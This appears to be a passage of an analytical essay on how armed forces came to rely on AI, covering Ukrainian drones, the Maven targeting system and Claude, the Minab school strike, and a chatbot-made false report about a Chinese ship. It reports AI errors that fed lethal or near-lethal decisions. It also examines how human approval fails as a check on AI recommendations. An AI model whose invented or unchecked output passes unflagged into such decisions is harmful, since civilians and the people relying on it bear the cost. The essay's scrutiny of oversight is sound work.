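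Suppose a drone costs $500 without AI guidance and $800 with it, and that the guidance raises the share of drones that reach the target area from 15 to 75 per cent. Each arrival then costs about $3,300 without the guidance and $1,100 with it. A unit that flew 20 drones of each kind would expect three arrivals without the guidance and 15 with it, so it could see within days that the guidance was worth buying. A drone that arrives may still miss, however, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise.

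A drone that crashes in a field wastes $800, but one that attacks Ukrainian soldiers takes lives, however cheap it was. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. If all of them chose their own targets, and one in 1,000 chose a friendly one, Ukraine would attack its own side nine times a day. An army can therefore accept drones that often fail to reach their targets and still demand near-perfect reliability before letting drones choose what to attack.

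Some Ukrainian drones can recognise and classify targets, and some can continue towards a target the pilot has already selected if jamming cuts the radio link. But every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, although soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Many crews have dealt with jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a human in control.

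Steckler says operators choose the cable over autonomy because humans still outperform the software, though the choice could also reflect distrust. The head of The Fourth Law, who has a strong incentive to promote autonomy, said in January 2026 that claims about drone swarms were "overstated". Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said that AI is used almost everywhere but can make mistakes.

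Senior officers were slower than the troops to accept new kinds of drones. They at first resisted the small drones that pilots steer through a video link, and later the fibre-optic ones, because both seemed low-tech. They gave way when the alternative was losing more territory. More operational experience might not have persuaded them sooner, because they objected to the kind of weapon and not to its record.

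Ukraine's experience supports the first premise of the trust-lag argument, that a weapon changes how a force fights only if people rely on it. Piloted drones changed the war once soldiers used them in large numbers, while full autonomy has so far changed it little. Support is weaker for the third premise, that experience builds up at a pace set by people and events. The invasion and the three months pilots still need for training helped set that pace, but so did engineers who made guidance cheap enough to fit to thousands of expendable drones.

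### Maven before Iran

The Maven Smart System is the main American example of fast reliance on AI. It is a decision-support system, software that proposes targets, assessments or plans for a human to approve. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy forces, and suggests which weapons could strike a given target. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has described a steep rise in the number of targets the military could process each day. By Steckler's account, the number was fewer than 100 before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the Pentagon added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

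These figures measure speed, not accuracy, and they far exceed the number of strikes. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. If staff could process 5,000 targets a day, they had about 15 times the capacity they needed and could have spent longer checking each one.

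Commanders came to trust Maven over several years. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Google, the first contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, and the software company Palantir later became the main contractor. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* traces the current system to exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. A Washington Post report, summarised in Mail.ru's *WP*, found that the people running the Iran operation already had extensive experience with Maven, having used earlier versions during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and to support Israel after the attacks of October 2023.

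| Date | Maven's spread |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon starts the project |
| 2020 | Scarlet Dragon exercises begin |
| 2021 | Staff use it during the withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| May 2024 | A five-year contract extends it to thousands of users |
| Late 2024 | The Pentagon starts adding Claude |
| Mid-2025 | More than 20,000 people use it |
| February 2026 | The war with Iran begins |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 people use it |

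Palantir's 2024 Project Maven contract covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By the latest count, more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

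The military therefore spent about seven years getting used to Maven, then added Claude, a much more capable component, and used it in war little more than a year later. The third premise describes those seven years better than the period that followed. Officers learned the original system at the pace set by exercises and crises, but they did not have to start over with Claude, because it was added to software they already used.

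The earlier experience probably didn't give them good grounds to rely on the new component. Computer vision might mistake a lorry for a missile launcher, while a language model might invent a fact when it summarises a report. Someone who has spent years learning to spot the first mistake has had little practice with the second. The operations also differed, since an evacuation does not prepare staff to strike hundreds of targets a day.

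Most users also had little experience of any version of Maven, even though the military had used it for nine years. If Maven had about 20,000 users in mid-2025 and 100,000 in September 2026, at least four in five of the later group had used it for less than about 15 months. Many of them may never choose a target, and the Washington Post's claim concerns the smaller group running the operation.

### Users who did not want to give Claude up

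On 3 March 2026, days after the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its model for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens. Hegseth's order barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out.

Many users objected to dropping Claude. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some deliberately delayed the change, and others prepared to return to Claude if the dispute ended. One IT contractor said career technical staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

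The word "finally" suggests that operators had been slow to win over, which favours the trust-lag argument. But the complaint about Grok favours the view that performance drives trust, because these users were comparing the quality of models. Contractors who have built their business around a tool may also overstate how much the troops would miss it.

Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, estimated that certifying a replacement for Claude could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon seems to have moved faster. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked migration due to finish about seven months after the order. What users had learned about Claude's typical mistakes may be of little use with its replacements, which could make different ones. The online workers who partnered with Marvin lost money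 for this reason when an update changed its errors.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

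The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 23 October the Pentagon still had not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about AI's part comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

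The basic mistake was in an American database that still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but satellite images showed that walls now separated the school from the compound and that the school had its own entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Los Angeles Times also identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

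Maven's contribution is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also citing Bloomberg, says officials thought some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

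Nobody has established that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who knows how such headquarters work, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in this case, though this was his opinion rather than a finding.

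If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by not looking for a problem that the machine had not flagged. Palantir's defence makes the staff's reliance look worse. They had learned that Maven was good at gathering information and turning it into a plan, and apparently assumed that it also checked whether the information was true. The Patriot crews of 2003 had similarly extended their trust in the system from missiles to aircraft.

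Human approval was also a weak safeguard if the person approving saw the same wrong entry as the software. Catching the mistake required a separate source, such as a recent satellite picture. The people who fired on the Tornado also lacked an independent check, but they had at most about a minute to find one.

The same mistake could have happened without AI, since the false record would have misled a human planner too. But such mistakes happen more often when a force strikes faster. If one target in 1,000 has a record as badly out of date as Minab's, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a site about once every 20 days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day will hit one about every day. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

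Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time to finalise targets. They also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff. People made both decisions. If a basic check takes half an hour, which is a guess, 50 analysts working ten-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. This suggests that the military could have done the checks, and that it lacked someone with orders to do them more than it lacked experience with Maven.

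Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such a tool might well have noticed the playground. It might also give staff more reason to stop checking for playgrounds themselves, so the military would need to test how often the tool misses one.

The Minab strike suggests that the third premise should be amended, because AI can speed up the use of a system without speeding up the work of finding out when it was wrong. In large part because of AI, Central Command gained experience of using Maven very quickly, with 13,000 targets in 38 days, but it learned from that experience much more slowly. Nearly eight months after the strike, the inquiry was still unpublished, although the new tools show that Central Command had learned some lessons. By then, Maven had more than 100,000 users.

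This also makes it hard to judge whether reliance on Maven was justified overall. The Pentagon and Palantir have declined to comment on its performance in the war. Pictures taken after a strike usually show whether the building was destroyed, but may not show whether it was the kind of building listed in the database. The error rate therefore can't be calculated from one known disaster in 13,000 strikes. If one strike in 1,000 had hit the wrong kind of building, there would have been 13 such mistakes, and the public might have heard only about those that killed many people.

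### A false report about a Chinese ship

In one case in the same war, commanders relied on AI, apparently without knowing it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring about a Chinese ship in the Middle East allegedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely.

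They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises the CNN investigation. The analyst then used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

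CNN relied on unnamed sources, four of whom described how far the preparations had gone, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Its reporting indicates that the military came close to a dangerous operation because of a chatbot's mistake. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is less certain, because it depends on a judgement about what China would have done if Americans had boarded the ship.

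The analyst made an error of commission, as Shaw and Nave's participants did. The commanders, however, received a document that looked like every other intelligence report, and they trusted it because they trusted the analysts and procedures that normally produce such reports. Even a commander deeply suspicious of AI would have had no reason to apply that suspicion here. If analysts had been required to state where they used AI, she would at least have had a reason to question the report.

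The safeguard worked, though late, because someone looked again before anyone boarded the ship. It may not have worked every time. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A former senior official called the government's own tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

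This case weakens the first premise as an argument that adoption must be slow. As the premise holds, AI affected an operation only because commanders relied on its output. But this did not require any commander to choose to rely on AI, so their distrust could not have slowed adoption. The factor in the third premise did not slow it either, because an analyst can put a chatbot's answer into a report on the first day of using it.

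### Use by order

In January 2026 Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy, which called on the armed forces to become "AI-first". According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the memo announcing it promised to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel leading AI models at every classification level. Hegseth said the Pentagon would "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers.

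An order like this can give people access to AI and pressure them to use it, but it cannot make them believe its answers, so the number of Maven users is poor evidence of trust. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. An analyst who doubts Maven still has to use it if the older system is gone.

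Reliance can also fall without a loss of trust, as it did after the order to remove Claude. Users thought as highly of Claude on 4 March as they had on 2 March, but many began to give it up. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some went back to searching through data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Orders work better for some tools than for others. Administrators can remove a program from a secure network, and a headquarters can require its staff to plan every strike in Maven. They have less control over a helicopter squadron that leaves its drones behind, or a warship captain who puts off installing an update. Steckler similarly contrasts Maven, which senior headquarters can adopt centrally, with autonomous systems, which would require many separate units to change their habits.

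Senior commanders can follow the strategy and remain cautious by adopting AI while keeping the final decision for humans, which is essentially Cooper's position. This is reasonable if the humans have the time and information to refuse a bad recommendation. Otherwise, it mostly determines who takes the blame. Witnesses made a related point to Congress in September, warning that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

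### Machines that advise and machines that choose

Decision-support software has spread much faster than weapons that select their own targets. The number of Maven users grew fivefold in about 15 months. The Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades, an attack drone that had struggled in Ukraine.

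The difference may have several causes other than commanders' distrust, so it does not clearly support the trust-lag argument. Adding a Maven account takes minutes, while a drone needs a factory and a supply of motors and batteries. Two officials involved in Replicator mainly blamed bureaucracy. The AI small enough to run on a cheap drone still performs much worse than laboratory versions. The rules of engagement do not yet cover autonomous weapons, and Steckler asks whether a machine could ever claim to have fired in self-defence. Even commanders who want such weapons may not find a supplier, as Anthropic's refusal to support fully automated strikes shows.

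When those obstacles are small, a new weapon can reach combat quickly. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates set before launch, so a commander can use a copy the same way without trusting a machine to tell a soldier from a civilian.

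The line between advising and choosing is less clear in practice than in policy. The pilot of a Ukrainian drone that steers itself through the last few hundred metres has looked at the target and selected it. Maven looks less autonomous than the drone because it only displays recommendations, but an officer who approves one may know nothing about the site except what is in the database. If she could not have noticed that the target was wrong, she is depending on the system to choose it, even though she formally makes the decision.

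By that standard, armed forces may already rely on machines to choose targets more than the slow spread of autonomous weapons suggests. They can also test that reliance much better than they could before the war. The Pentagon could take a random sample of the 13,000 targets it struck, ask analysts with access to every database to establish what each site really was, and compare their answers with the records that Maven showed to the officers who approved the strikes. If the analysts found no mistakes in a sample of 300, the Pentagon could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 of the records were wrong. The work would take people weeks or months. AI could do it faster, but its answers would not be trustworthy unless someone had first checked that AI's accuracy.
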